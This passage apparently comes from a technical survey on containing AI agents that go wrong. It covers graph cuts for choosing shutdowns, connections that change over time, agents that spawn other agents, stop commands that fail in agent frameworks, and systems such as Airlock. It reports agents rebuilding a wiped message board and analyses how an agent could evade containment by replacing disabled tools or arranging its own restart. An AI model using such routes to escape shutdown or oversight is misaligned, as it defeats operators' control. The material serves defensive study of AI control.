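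The reason is easiest to see on a chart of exposed weight against cost. Mark the two entries on the priced list whose costs lie on either side of the budget, and join them with a straight line. No choice can lie below the line, because its bill would have been lower than theirs at the price where the two are equal. The height of the line at the budget is therefore a lower bound on the weight that any affordable choice leaves exposed. There are two cases:

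- If the budget is in the cheaper half of the line, the line there is at least half as high as at its cheaper end. The cheaper choice fits the budget and exposes at most twice the minimum.
- If the budget is in the dearer half, the dearer choice costs at most twice the budget. It exposes no more than the best affordable choice does.

The defender therefore has to accept either extra cost or extra exposure, but never both.

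Babay and colleagues state the result for undirected networks with a single source, where the defender removes connections of equal cost and every reachable node counts the same. The argument with the line uses only minimum cuts, so it also applies to directed networks, unequal costs, weighted resources and shutdowns of whole components. It does not apply when many components share a credential, because finding the minimum cost is then NP-hard.

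The guarantee is weaker than it sounds because doing nothing can satisfy it. In the earlier example, the agent has 100 accounts, each pair of accounts has its own database, and the defender can disable 50 accounts. Each shutdown protects more databases than the one before, so the priced list has only two entries: disable none, or disable all 100. Disabling none exposes all 4,950 databases, which is less than twice the minimum of 3,725, but disabling any 50 accounts would protect 1,225 of them. Disabling all 100 requires twice the budget, so a defender whose staff can make only 50 shutdowns can't use that entry.

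The line is still useful because it bounds the error of any other fast method. For the 100 accounts, its height at a budget of 50 is 2,475, the same bound that the linear relaxation gives. In the three-component example with a budget of 2, the bound is 1, which proves that disabling the runner and the queue is the best choice.

Babay and colleagues also extend the guarantee to diseases that cross each connection with some probability. They draw one random version of the network, solve the problem on that, and show that the result is within a constant factor of the best on both cost and expected infections. This requires a densely connected network. With 300 nodes and a transmission probability of 0.5 per connection, separating any part of the network from the rest must require removing at least 103 connections. Contact networks among people might meet that condition, but the ticketing tool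 in the example has only two connections. For general networks, they prove only that both factors grow no faster than *n*<sup>2/3</sup>, where *n* is the number of nodes. For 300 nodes, *n*<sup>2/3</sup> is about 45.

### Rankings and local search

Many methods ignore routes and rank components by a *centrality* measure, a score for how important a node's position is. Chen and colleagues describe dozens of these measures in their survey of critical nodes. The simplest, *degree*, is the number of connections a node has. The *H-index* is the largest number *h* such that the node has at least *h* neighbours with at least *h* connections each. The *k-shell* method repeatedly removes the nodes with the fewest connections and gives the highest scores to those removed last.

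In the example, the code runner and the message queue have four connections each and the ticketing tool has two. All three measures rank the runner and the queue above the ticketing tool, which happens to be right for a budget of 2. For a budget of 1, they lead to the same error as ATAG's risk score, which also favours well-connected components. If the ticketing tool also posted to five chat channels, its degree would rise to seven, and a defender ranking by degree would disable it first, leaving three critical resources exposed.

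Like the critical node problem, these scores do not depend on where the agent is. If the build server and its six workers all communicated with one another, they would have the highest scores on the map by all three measures, but disabling them would protect nothing.

A better ranking counts only the shortest routes from the agent to critical resources. The runner and the queue each lie on half the shortest routes to each of three resources and score 1.5, while the ticketing tool scores 1. But a defender who follows this ranking can still use up the budget without cutting off any resource. If three parallel components led to six resources, each component would score 2. A defender with a budget of 2 would disable two of them, leaving all six resources reachable through the third, when disabling the ticketing tool would have protected the payment service.

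Babay and colleagues report that rankings by degree or centrality work quite well against epidemics on many kinds of networks, but have no guarantee except on a few special random networks. A ranking is probably most useful as a starting point for another method.

In *local search*, the defender starts with any set of shutdowns that fits the budget and tries swapping one disabled component for another. They keep a swap if it protects more weight, and stop when no swap helps. Suppose greedy selection has disabled the ticketing tool and the code runner. Swapping the ticketing tool for the message queue reduces the exposed resources from three to one.

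Local search can still get stuck when several swaps work only together. Suppose three parallel components each lead to the same ten resources, three other tools lead to one separate resource each, and the budget is three shutdowns. Greedy selection disables the three tools and protects three resources. Disabling the three parallel components would protect ten, but swapping any one tool for a parallel component protects only two, so the search stops. Restarting from many random selections makes the search more likely to find the better set. The priced cut finds it immediately at a price of 0.35 shutdowns per resource, because protecting the ten resources is worth 3.5 shutdowns and takes three, while protecting each single resource is worth 0.35 and takes one.

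How close these methods come to the best choice in practice depends on the problem. The two fast methods in Hida and Tsuchiya's tests fell far short of the exact solutions. But on the problem of asking an administrator about routes, described below, every fast method came very close to the optimum on tiny networks.

### A planner that proposes several fixes

All the methods so far need a cost for every shutdown, which administrators may find hard to estimate. *SPEAR* (Podder, Caglar and colleagues, 2025) therefore offers several solutions and lets the administrator choose. The tool describes a network in the language of AI planning, where each attack is an action with preconditions and effects. A planner then searches for a sequence of attacks that reaches the protected server.

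SPEAR finds fixes by searching over sets of changes, such as upgrading a program or removing a connection. It examines smaller sets first and, among sets of the same size, prioritizes those that block more of a few sample attacks. It discards any set that would cut off legitimate access to the server. When a set blocks every attack, SPEAR saves it and ignores larger sets that contain it.

If every change has the same weight, the first solution SPEAR finds uses the fewest possible changes. But SPEAR stops after examining a fixed number of sets, so it may not find a solution. The solution with the fewest changes also may not be the least disruptive. On a test network with six servers, SPEAR proposed four ways to protect the administration server, each with two changes. One was to upgrade some monitoring software and modify a component of the web server. Podder and colleagues note that an administrator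 might prefer this to another pair of changes that SPEAR gives the same weight.

The experiments measured running times but did not compare the solutions with those of another method. On random networks of 30 nodes, finding two solutions took an average of 28 minutes with the preference for blocking sample attacks and 54 minutes without it. The times varied widely, and networks of 20 nodes took even longer on average. On the six-server network, the preference slowed the search for four of the six possible targets because generating the sample attacks took more time than it saved.

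By comparison, Ngo's integer program took 0.12 seconds on a network of 1,624 nodes. SPEAR is slower partly because it solves a harder problem. Its attacks can undo conditions that earlier ones established, and the researchers prove that deciding whether an attack can succeed is then PSPACE-complete. Most computer scientists believe such problems are harder than NP-complete ones. On a containment map, the agent never loses access by gaining more, so one search finds everything it can reach. A defender who can describe the deployment that way has little reason to use the slower model. Presenting several different solutions works with any of the other methods.

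### Asking an administrator about one route at a time

*Adaptive Wizard for Removing Cross-Tier Misconfigurations in Active Directory* (Ngo, Guo and Nguyen, IJCAI 2025) describes a program that lets the administrator choose which connections to remove. The program shows one complete route from a low-privilege account to the most powerful ones, and the administrator removes the connection on it that is easiest to do without. The program then picks the next route based on what was removed, and continues until no route is left or it has shown the maximum number allowed. It is designed to show as few routes as possible.

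The program needs to forecast which connection on a route the administrator will remove. Each connection has a score for how likely it is that someone can safely remove it, so an outdated permission would get a high score. The probability that the administrator chooses a connection on the route is proportional to its score. If a route has three connections with scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the administrator removes the first with a probability of 60%.

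Ngo and colleagues prove that finding the best order of questions is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting all the solutions to any problem in NP. Their exact method could handle at most 17 nodes and 32 connections. They compared it with several fast methods:

- The greedy method asks about the route whose answer should close the most other routes. Here returns do diminish, because a removed connection can only close routes that are still open. The method therefore has a guarantee: with *P* possible routes, it needs on average at most (ln *P*)² times the minimum number of questions. For 1,000 routes, that factor is about 48.
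- The look-ahead method considers 16 promising routes and plans four questions ahead.
- Two learned methods, PPO and SAC, use *reinforcement learning*, in which a program improves by trial and error on simulated cases.

The average numbers of questions on four of the networks were as follows. The minimum cut is a lower bound on the number of questions because each question removes only one connection.

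| Network | Minimum cut | Exact | Look-ahead | Greedy | PPO | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, 17 nodes | Not reported | 2.383 | 2.383 | 2.385 | 2.383 | 2.384 |
| Synthetic, 1,047 nodes | 3 | No result | 4.409 | 4.534 | 4.425 | 4.490 |
| Synthetic, 10,070 nodes | 3 | No result | 3.568 | 3.590 | 3.573 | 3.575 |
| Real university, 125,444 nodes, limit of 30 questions | 8 | No result | 18.555 | 18.840 | 18.835 | 18.560 |

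On all four networks small enough for the exact method, every fast method came within about 0.2% of the optimum. This is weak evidence about larger networks, because these problems took only two or three questions and so gave the methods few chances to make mistakes. On the university network, the averages were more than twice the minimum cut. Some of that gap is unavoidable, since the administrator chooses which connection to remove and may not pick one in the minimum cut. Nobody knows how much of the gap a better method could close.

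The learned methods did about as well as the look-ahead method on the synthetic networks. They did slightly worse on the university network with a limit of 20 questions, averaging 17.7 and 18.0 questions against 17.5. Ngo and colleagues suspect that the learned methods favour immediate gains, which matters more when there are many questions to ask. But the differences are small, and the averages for that network come from only 200 trials. The learned methods also needed training on powerful graphics processors, so a defender has little reason to prefer them based on these tests.

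Asking about whole routes worked much better than an earlier approach that asks whether the administrator would remove a single connection. With a limit of ten questions, the look-ahead method closed every route in 459 to 504 of 512 trials on three synthetic networks, while a learned version of the earlier approach succeeded in 96 to 144. The comparison assumes that the administrator can refuse in the earlier approach but must always remove something in the new one. The trials simulated these answers, and a real administrator might find every connection on a route essential. Even if the simulation is accurate, a large network would need about 18 questions, which would suit a planned clean-up better than an emergency.

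## Connections that change and agents that respond

The methods so far choose the shutdowns once, for a map that stays the same. An agent may notice that a component is off and look for another route, but on a fixed and complete map this doesn't change the result, because reach already counts every open path from the source.

The agent's response does matter if the defender is minimising a probability or a delay. An agent with two independent routes, each with a 50% chance of success, succeeds half the time if it commits to one, but 75% of the time if it can try the other after a failure. An agent that sees the shutdowns also avoids losing time on closed routes. The response matters too if connections open after the shutdowns, or if the agent can replace a disabled component. In these cases the defender's map left out something that could happen later.

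### Connections that open and close

Many connections exist only some of the time. A nightly backup job may open a connection for ten minutes, and a temporary credential may work for an hour. A *temporal graph* labels each edge with the times when it is open. A path counts only if the agent can use its edges in order, each while it is open. If the agent can reach the code runner only at 10:00, and the code runner can reach the customer database only at 9:00, the agent has no path to the database that morning. A graph that included both edges without their times would show a false route, and a graph of the connections open at any single moment can miss a real one.

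Takashita illustrates the missing route with four components, numbered 0 to 3. The defender wants to keep components 0 and 1 apart from components 2 and 3. The open connections alternate:

| Step | Open connections | Number between the two halves |
|---|---|---|
| Even | 0–1 and 2–3 | 0 |
| Odd | 0–2 and 1–3 | 2 |

A defender who inspects the system at an even step finds nothing to block, but an intruder at component 0 can move to component 1 at that step and to component 3 at the next. To keep the halves apart permanently, the defender has to block both 0–2 and 1–3. A defender who knows the schedule can block them only at odd steps, which averages one active block per step instead of two.

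The large case works the same way with 16,384 components, each with a 14-digit binary number. At any step, each component connects only to the one whose number differs in one particular digit, and that digit changes from step to step. The two halves differ in the first digit, so connections between them are open at only one step in 14. An inspection at a random moment therefore finds no open connection between the halves 93% of the time, although the defender has to block 8,192 connections between them. An intruder that starts at one component reaches 99% of the others in 14 steps.

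Adding a few permanent connections may mislead the defender even more. If a permanent ring connects all the components, a typical inspection finds two connections between the halves, but the defender has to block 8,194. Takashita argues that a defender may distrust an inspection that finds no connections but will not distrust one that finds two.

Without the ring, a defender who knows the schedule needs only 8,192 / 14, or about 585, blocks on average. If all 14 sets of connections were always open, the defender would need 8,192 permanent blocks. The lower number requires an exact clock, because a defender who is one step late blocks the wrong connections and the intruder gets across every time.

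A defender who doesn't know the schedule can watch for a while and then permanently block every connection seen between the halves. Let *T* be the number of steps before the schedule repeats and *w* the number of steps the defender watches, starting at a random moment. If all the temporary connections between the halves open at the same step, the defender contains the intruder with probability

$$\min\left(1, \frac{w}{T}\right)$$

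Watching seven of the 14 steps therefore works half the time. It worked in 55% of simulated trials, which is close to the formula's prediction given the limited number of trials. The expected number of blocks on temporary connections also rises in proportion to the number of steps watched.

The formula no longer applies if the agent can choose when to open a connection. The agent can then defeat any watch shorter than the full cycle by waiting until the defender stops watching and opening a connection at a step the defender did not see. Some fixed schedules are just as hard to watch. Certain optical data-centre networks connect every pair of server racks directly once per cycle, which spreads the connections between the halves over many steps. When Takashita simulated such a schedule, watching all but one step never contained the intruder.

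The rotating wiring is artificial, and a real network changed far less. Takashita compared snapshots of the connections between the networks that make up the Internet. For regions of 50, 200 and 1,000 networks, he counted the connections a defender would have to block to isolate the region. Excluding connections to new networks, the total over about two years was 1.8 to 2.0 times the number in a typical snapshot in 1997–2000, and 1.5 to 1.6 times in 2024–2026. The same ratio for the artificial wiring with the ring is 4,097. No such measurement exists for agent deployments. They may change faster than the Internet if agents open sessions and start tools on demand.

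The safe approach is to draw an arrow for every connection that could open while the containment lasts, and accept some false routes. An operator who controls when connections open can do better. Takashita gives the example of an isolated computer that receives files only on storage devices carried to it by hand. The people who carry the devices decide when a connection exists, so they can check every transfer without predicting a schedule. Similarly, an operator can hold the nightly backup job until someone has checked it. This still fails if there is a connection nobody knew about.

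Changing connections also make cuts harder to compute, even if each switch stops only one component. Takashita cites a 2020 proof by Zschoche and colleagues that finding the fewest components to disable is NP-hard in a temporal graph, where connections change over time, even with one source and one target. The defender can turn a temporal graph into an ordinary one by copying every component for each moment, with arrows that lead forward in time. But permanently disabling a component removes all its copies, so one switch affects many parts of the graph, as revoking a shared credential does.

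### Replacing what the defender disabled

Agents may also create connections that nobody scheduled. According to *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI rebuilt a shared software service in early July 2026, which also wiped a message board that its agents had improvised there. OpenAI's technical report says that testing resumed on July 7 and that agents had a new message board on July 8. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents had used the new board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files by July 13.

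This shows that agents can restore a route within days once the component it ran through is back in service. It was not a test of deliberate containment, because the people in charge of the response did not know how important the message board was.

A defender can account for replacement by adding to the map any component that makes it possible. Suppose the deployment in the example also has a launcher that the agent can use to start a new code runner. The new runner would have the same access as the old one, so the map needs arrows from the launcher to the customer database, the file backup and the deployment pipeline. Three components now lead to these resources, so a budget of 2 cannot protect them. The best choice is to disable the ticketing tool, which protects the payment service and leaves the other three resources exposed. A defender whose map omitted the launcher would disable the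 code runner and the message queue, and the agent could then start a new runner and reach all four resources.

The defender may be able to disable something that the replacement also needs. If every runner uses the same credential, revoking it stops both the existing runner and any new one. The defender can then revoke the credential and disable the message queue, which again leaves only the payment service exposed. This works only if the launcher cannot obtain a new credential.

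Clearing an agent's memory can fail for a similar reason. Takashita used the tool inventory from his coding-agent session to examine which types of effect would remain after the agent lost its working context. Six of the ten would, including changes saved to a code repository, messages already sent and tasks scheduled for later. Removing the tools listed as giving network access would have closed none of these six channels. An idle agent with no open connection could therefore have already arranged for the system to restart it. These results come from the agent's own description of its tools, and nobody tested them by resetting the agent.

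### Agents that start further agents

An agent that can start other agents may grow in number faster than operators can shut them down. In Takashita's model, every agent asks to start *b* new agents, and a reviewer or program approves each request independently with probability *p*. Each agent then starts an average of

$$m = bp$$

new agents. If *m* is at most 1, the population eventually dies out. If *m* is above 1, it may grow without limit. The approval rate therefore has a threshold of 1/*b*. If agents make eight requests each, the threshold is 12.5%.

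The same model gives the probability *q* that the population dies out. This happens if the reviewer refuses each of the first agent's requests or approves it but all of the new agent's descendants die out, so

$$q = (1 - p + pq)^b$$

The correct value is the smallest solution between 0 and 1. With two requests per agent and an approval rate of 55%, *q* is (0.45 / 0.55)², or about 67%, which leaves a 33% chance of unlimited growth. With eight requests per agent, the simulations gave these results:

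| Requests approved | Average new agents per agent | Runs that reached 100,000 agents |
|---|---|---|
| 11.3% | 0.9 | 0% |
| 13.8% | 1.1 | 20.9% |
| 18.8% | 1.5 | 65.1% |
| 37.5% | 3.0 | 97.4% |

So a reviewer who refused 86% of requests would still lose control in about a fifth of runs. Growth can also be fast. When each agent started three others on average, runs that reached 100,000 agents typically took 11 generations. If users approved new agents at the 93% rate that one vendor reported for permission prompts, two requests per agent would be enough to exceed the threshold.

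Takashita concludes that refusing requests is unnecessary below the threshold and insufficient above it. This is misleading because refusals keep the approval rate low. If the reviewer in the table approved everything, each agent would start eight more. Staying below the threshold also may not be enough. With an average of 0.9 new agents per agent, the expected total is 1 / (1 − 0.9), or ten agents including the first, and any of them could reach a critical resource.

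A limit on the total number of agents works at any approval rate if the agents cannot get around it. In the simulations, a limit of 4,096 necessarily kept the population below 100,000. But that limit would allow more than three times as many agents as used the message board in July, so operators would probably want a much lower one. The model also assumes that approvals are independent, so a reviewer who became more suspicious after each request could do better than the formula predicts.

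### Shutdowns in several rounds

If the agent spreads gradually, the defender may shut down some components, see what happens and then shut down more. The classical model for this is the *firefighter problem*, which Bert Hartnell introduced in 1995. A fire starts at one node. In each round, the defender protects one node that is not yet burning, and the fire then spreads to every unprotected neighbour of a burning node. In the firebreak problem, the defender instead places all the protection at once.

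Timing can matter more than value. Suppose the agent's routes look like this:

```
agent
├── job scheduler
│   └── report tool → sales database (weight 6)
└── mail tool → customer list (weight 5)
```

The defender disables one component per round, and the agent then moves one step along every open route. If the defender starts with the more valuable branch by disabling the job scheduler, the agent takes over the mail tool and reaches the customer list in the next round. If the defender disables the mail tool first, the agent takes over the job scheduler, but the defender can still disable the report tool in time to protect both resources.

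On a tree where all shutdowns cost the same, the one-off problem is easy, but the firefighter problem is still hard. *Complexity of the multilevel critical node problem* (Nabli, Carvalho and Hosteins, 2022) cites a proof that the firefighter problem is NP-complete on trees in which no node has more than three connections. Hartnell and Qiyan Li showed in 2000 that a greedy defender, who always protects the heaviest branch still available, saves at least half of the maximum on any tree. In the example above, the greedy choice saves a weight of 6 out of 11.

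Two of the model's assumptions may not hold for AI agents. In the model, the defender cannot protect a node that is already burning, but an operator may be able to shut down the mail tool after the agent reaches it and before the agent opens the customer list. The model's fire also spreads only one step per round. An agent that can take dozens of steps between two shutdowns will have reached everything it can before the second, so the defender should treat the first round as the only one.

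Operators can also act before they know which agent will go wrong. The *multilevel critical node problem*, which Baggio and colleagues introduced, has three stages, each with its own budget:

1. The defender makes some components immune.
2. An attacker who can see these choices takes over some of the others.
3. The defender sees the attack and protects more components to stop it spreading.

If *D* is the set of immune components, *I* the set attacked directly, *P* the set protected afterwards and *s* the total value of the components that stay safe, the defender looks for

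$$\max_D \; \min_I \; \max_P \; s(D, I, P)$$

Suppose five agents are in a row, each exchanges messages with its neighbours, and each stage allows one component. The defender should make the middle agent immune. Whichever other agent the attacker then takes over, the defender can protect that agent's one remaining neighbour, so only one agent is lost. If the defender made the second agent immune instead, the attacker could take over the fourth. The defender could then save only one of the fourth agent's two neighbours and would lose two agents.

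Each stage can make the problem harder. For a problem in NP, it is quick to check a proposed solution: given a set of shutdowns, a single search finds what the agent can still reach. Checking a proposed preparation is harder because it has to work against every possible attack. The class $\Sigma_2^p$ contains problems that ask whether some choice works against every response. The class $\Sigma_3^p$ adds one more stage, such as whether some preparation allows a good enough defence after every attack. A problem is *complete* for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as everything else in it. Nabli and colleagues classify the stages as follows:

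| Decision | Equal costs and values, connections in both directions | Unequal costs and values |
|---|---|---|
| Respond to a known attack | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Attack when no response will follow | Polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Attack when a response will follow | NP-hard | $\Sigma_2^p$-complete |
| Prepare when no response will follow | NP-complete | $\Sigma_2^p$-complete |
| Prepare when a response will follow | NP-hard | $\Sigma_3^p$-complete |

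The results for unequal costs and values hold whether or not the connections have a direction, so they apply to agent deployments. Responding to a known attack is essentially the budgeted reach problem. The two higher classes are probably much harder than NP, though nobody has proved it.

An operator can often list the possible attacks instead. If any of ten agents could fail, but only one at a time, there are ten cases. A single integer program can choose the preparation and a separate response for each case so that the worst result is as good as possible. It needs about ten times as many unknowns as the program for one known source. The list grows quickly if several agents can fail together. With 50 agents, there are 50 single failures but 19,600 sets of three.

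### An agent that changes route after a failure

If attempts can fail, the agent's best plan depends on which ones have already failed. *Security Games on Series-Parallel Attack Graphs with Adaptive Attackers* (Tan, Chin and Ling, 2026) studies an attacker who tries to get past one *control* at a time, such as a login or a firewall, and can switch to any other control within reach after each attempt. Repeated failures at a control never improve the chance of success, and after a fixed number of failures the control locks permanently. Reaching the target after time *T* is worth *e*<sup>−λ*T*</sup> to the attacker, so delay reduces the attacker's gain. The defender divides a fixed amount of delay among the controls rather than disabling anything.

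One of their examples shows why switching matters. Control A leads straight to the target, takes 2.5 units of time and always gives way. Control B takes 1 unit and also always gives way, but behind it are 20 further controls. Each takes 0.1 units, allows one attempt and gives way 10% of the time, and getting past any one of them is enough to reach the target.

An attacker limited to one route would choose A, because any one route through B fails 90% of the time. But an attacker who can keep switching has an 88% chance of getting past at least one of the 20. With λ = 1, the best plan through B has an expected value of 0.177, compared with 0.082 for A. A defender who assumed the attacker would commit to one route might put all the extra delay on A, where it would not slow the better attack.

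The number of possible plans grows exponentially, but there is a shortcut if the graph is *series-parallel*, meaning that one can build it from single connections by repeatedly joining pieces end to end or side by side. Tan and colleagues prove that every control then has a score, called an *index*, and that the attacker does best by always trying the available control with the highest index. The index is the value an alternative would need for the attacker to be indifferent between taking it now and making one more attempt first. For a control directly in front of the target, with attempt time *ℓ* and chance of success *p*, the index α satisfies

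$$\alpha = \beta\,\big(p + (1-p)\,\alpha\big), \qquad \text{so} \qquad \alpha = \frac{\beta p}{1 - \beta(1-p)}, \qquad \text{where } \beta = e^{-\lambda \ell}$$

In the example, A has an index of 0.082, and each of the 20 controls behind B has an index of 0.487. Once past B, the attacker should try all 20 before trying A.

Computing all the indices takes time at worst proportional to the total number of permitted attempts times the depth of nesting in the graph. In tests, this took less than 15 seconds on every graph, while a general method did not finish on any of them within 15 minutes. Finding the best division of delay took longer, from 11 minutes to more than two and a half hours on eight processor cores, so a defender would have to do it before an incident. The largest graphs had 600 controls but were synthetic, and the two taken from published attack models had only 11 and 12 controls.

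Many agent deployments may not be series-parallel. The original example is series-parallel if the database, the backup and the pipeline count as one resource, but it would no longer be if the code runner could also post to the message queue. Another difficulty is that some actions need several things at once, as when a refund needs both the ticketing tool and the approval service. Tan and colleagues show that finding the attacker's best plan becomes NP-hard if some steps require the attacker to get past several controls in any order.

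### When to choose shutdowns at random

A defender may gain by choosing at random which components to disable if the agent cannot see which ones are off and a wrong guess has consequences for the agent. Suppose the defender can disable either the code runner, which is the only route to resources with a total weight of 3, or the ticketing tool, which is the only route to a resource of weight 1, but not both. If the agent tries to use a disabled component, an alarm goes off and operators stop the agent completely.

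If the defender always disables the code runner, the agent can learn this and use the ticketing tool instead, exposing a weight of 1. If the defender disables the code runner with probability *x*, the expected exposed weight is 3(1 − *x*) when the agent tries the code runner and *x* when it tries the ticketing tool. These are equal when *x* is 3/4, giving 0.75 whichever tool the agent tries, which is lower than any fixed choice can guarantee.

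If the agent can try again after a failure, the same policy does worse than always disabling the code runner. The agent finds whichever route is open, so the expected exposed weight is 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 3 = 1.5, compared with 1 if the code runner is always disabled. Randomising cannot help in the budgeted reach problem for the same reason. The agent reaches everything that is still reachable after the actual shutdowns, and the average exposed weight over several sets of shutdowns is never lower than the weight for the best set.

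Changing the connections themselves at random can confuse an agent that relies on an old map. But Takashita points out that this also outdates the defender's map, so the defender has to receive every change as reliably as the components do.

Random timing is often more useful for inspections than for shutdowns, because inspections stop less legitimate work. An agent that knows when the defender will look can wait until afterwards. If the defender instead picks two of every 14 steps at random to inspect, and the agent needs one of the 14 to cross, the defender has a one in seven chance of seeing it cross. If the agent has to cross once in each of ten 14-step cycles, and the defender picks new steps each cycle, the chance of seeing it at least once rises to 79%.

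## Shutting down parts of a running agent system: timing, lost work and test results

Agents keep working while a defender shuts components down. Between the alert and the time a component stops, more agents may read the faulty output, and actions already under way may reach a critical resource. The disabled components also do legitimate work, some of it unrelated to the fault.

Zhan and colleagues found that a defender may have only seconds to act. In their smart-home service, the first wrong lamp command that could still be prevented typically went out 7.6 seconds after the late alert. In their main tests, the slowest 1% of shutdown commands to the busiest site could take 2.3 seconds or more. A person who had to approve each shutdown would probably be too late.

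Cancelling the actions already in the queue would have achieved almost nothing. In the seven test workflows, a late alert typically came when the contamination had reached five tasks, about half of those it would eventually reach. By then, the agents had issued only one of the 76 harmful actions that were still preventable. The other 75 would come from work that had not yet run, so the defender had to predict where the contamination would spread.

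### Whether a stop command takes effect

A component that the defender disables is off on the map, but in practice it may keep running after the software reports that it has stopped. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested the stop commands of six widely used open-source agent frameworks, including LangGraph, the OpenAI Agents SDK and Microsoft's Agent Framework. Each test ran a small fixed workflow without an AI model and recorded whether an action took effect after the run was paused, cancelled or timed out.

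Cancellation could fail in all six frameworks. In the five Python frameworks, cancelling a run did not stop a tool running on a separate thread, which carries on independently of the rest of the program, so the tool's action took effect after the framework had reported the cancellation. Tools written so that Python could interrupt them stopped cleanly in the three frameworks where Khan tested them, but the JavaScript framework could not interrupt even tools of this kind. Whether a shutdown works can therefore depend on how a programmer wrote the tool, and a map of the deployment does not show this.

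*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) describes the same fault in a program for running a single agent. When someone interrupted a 30-second command, the program immediately reported it as aborted, but the command ran to the end and completed its action in all three trials.

Pausing for approval could fail too. In the five frameworks that can ask a person to approve an action, the request paused only its own branch of the work. If the agent had started another action in the same step, that action went ahead during the pause, too early for a rejection to prevent it. Khan then connected four language models to LangGraph and gave them three tasks likely to produce this pattern. An action took effect during the pause in 215 of 1,200 runs.

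That rate depends heavily on the task. In an independent set of simulated customer-service conversations, the models Khan tested usually gathered information first and then acted one step at a time, so the fault could rarely occur. But when he gave GPT-4o five kinds of job that each required two separate actions, such as deploying software and notifying the team, it requested both at once in all 500 runs. An operator whose agents work step by step is therefore relying on a tendency of the model that may not hold for other tasks.

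Khan's remedy is a separate program called SoundGate, which every action must pass through just before it takes effect. If someone has paused or cancelled the run, SoundGate holds or refuses the action, whatever the framework does. With SoundGate, no action took effect during a pause in the same 1,200 runs, and each permitted write took about a millisecond longer. SoundGate works only if no action can reach the outside world without passing through it, a condition called *complete mediation*.

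A defender should therefore test each switch on the tool it is supposed to stop, and check at the resource itself whether the tool has stopped acting on it. If a cancel button fails this test, the defender should not mark it on the map as a dependable switch.

### Cutting off the agent that raised the alarm

If the switches work, the simplest response is to let the flagged agent finish but block its outgoing messages. *G-Safeguard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) automates this for groups of agents that discuss a question over several rounds. After each round, the system builds a graph with agents as nodes and messages as edges. A *graph neural network*, which evaluates each node partly using information from its neighbours, estimates the probability that each agent is under attack. The system then removes all outgoing connections from suspicious agents for the next round.

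In one test, GPT-4o-mini agents arranged in a chain answered common-sense questions while attackers among them spread false information. At the start, 29% of the agents gave wrong or malicious answers. After three rounds, the share was 46% without the network's protection and 27.5% with it. The network was trained on groups of eight agents but also worked on larger ones. In a group of 65, it reduced the share of wrong or malicious answers after three rounds from 51% to 12%.

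Protection did not always help. Among Claude 3.5 Haiku agents in a chain, when the attack came through a tool, the share was higher with protection (29%) than without it (21%). All five models were several generations behind those of late 2026.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some agents are already compromised by the time their system identifies an attacker. In a discussion this may not matter much, because an agent that stops receiving false claims can change its answer in the next round. But an agent that controls a device may act on what it has already read, and nobody can undo the action.

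### Hold broadly, confirm, then release

Airlock, Zhan and colleagues' containment system, also looks for agents that have already read the faulty output. Each machine, which they call a site, runs a trusted program that relays every message and action from the agents there. The agents never hold device credentials. The site program logs what each task reads and does, and checks every protected action again at the moment it would take effect, much as SoundGate does. It can temporarily hold a task, everything the task sends out, or a single message, and can permanently revoke a permission or credential.

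After an alert, a central coordinator takes six steps:

1. **Trace the contamination.** Start from the faulty output and follow the logs forward. A task is contaminated if it used the output of another task after that task became contaminated.
2. **Draw the live work.** Build a graph of running tasks, unread messages and pending actions, and add whatever each task's permissions would let it do next. Finished work stays off this graph, so the graph does not grow with the length of the log.
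3. **Count only switches that can act in time.** Leave out any connection that a switch would close too late, then compute a minimum cut.
4. **Hold broadly.** Apply the cut, and also hold whatever is sent out by any task the contamination could still reach. If a harmful action may come too soon, freeze every connection leading out of the contaminated part that has a switch.
5. **Confirm.** Wait until every site has applied its commands and the coordinator has read the relevant logs. Trace the contamination again and check that no route to a protected action remains.
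6. **Release.** Compute a new minimum cut, apply any switches it adds, and lift the holds it does not need.

The third step shrinks *R*(*a*), the set of connections that switch *a* closes in the grouped cut. Let *L*(*a*) be the time its command needs to take effect, β an allowance for planning, and *d*(*e*) the earliest time at which connection *e* could be used. The coordinator replaces *R*(*a*) with

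$$\hat{R}(a) = \{\, e \in R(a) \;:\; t_{\text{now}} + \beta + L(a) < d(e) \,\}$$

Suppose one credential allows both a refund that will go out in 0.3 seconds and a database deletion due in two seconds. By default, Zhan and colleagues allow 0.05 seconds for planning and 0.4 seconds for a command, so revoking the credential would take effect after 0.45 seconds, in time to stop the deletion but not the refund. The cut must also include a faster switch for the refund, such as a hold at the payment service that acts within 0.1 seconds.

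These times are estimates, so the coordinator does not rely on them when deciding what to release. In the fifth step, each site replies with its current position in its log, and the coordinator waits until it has read each log up to that position. Suppose an agent sends a message to a second agent at another site, and a moment later the first agent's site revokes its permission to control the lamps. If the coordinator had not yet read about the message, it might release the second agent while that agent was acting on contaminated information.

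Zhan and colleagues prove that once the confirmation is complete, no contaminated task can carry out a protected action, even while the coordinator is lifting holds. The proof assumes that the coordinator knows the true origin of the fault, that mediation is complete, and that the site programs and logs are trustworthy. The guarantee also requires the broad hold. When they left out the holds on tasks that the contamination could still reach, contaminated actions got through in 31 of 400 simulated runs.

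Harm can still occur between the alert and the confirmation. In the main tests, the median interval was 0.18 seconds, and 90% of intervals were no longer than 0.55 seconds.

Airlock's default setting, *full quarantine*, is simpler and needs no minimum cut. It pauses every contaminated task, revokes the task's permissions to act and holds all its output.

### Comparing ways to stop a spreading fault

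For the main comparison, Zhan and colleagues ran 54 tests of each strategy on the seven-agent test workflows. In 42 of them, the fault spread only when agents read one another's output. In the other 12, contaminated tasks could also take unplanned actions and start further tasks. A run counted as clean if no contaminated task carried out a protected action after the alert. *Work kept* is the share of healthy work at risk that finished without having to be redone.

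| What the defender stops | Clean runs out of 54 | Median work kept | Median control messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the faulty output | 3 | 100% | 0 |
| The flagged agent's future connections | 12 | 100% | 2 |
| The flagged agent's team | 15 | 99% | 1 |
| Every task downstream in the plan | 54 | 38% | 34 |
| All protected actions by anyone | 54 | 65% | 7 |
| Contaminated output and actions, without pausing tasks | 54 | 94% | 7 |
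| Every contaminated task (full quarantine) | 54 | 83% | 12 |
| Switches in the optimised cut | 54 | 100% | 26.5 |
| Switches chosen greedily | 54 | 100% | 25.5 |

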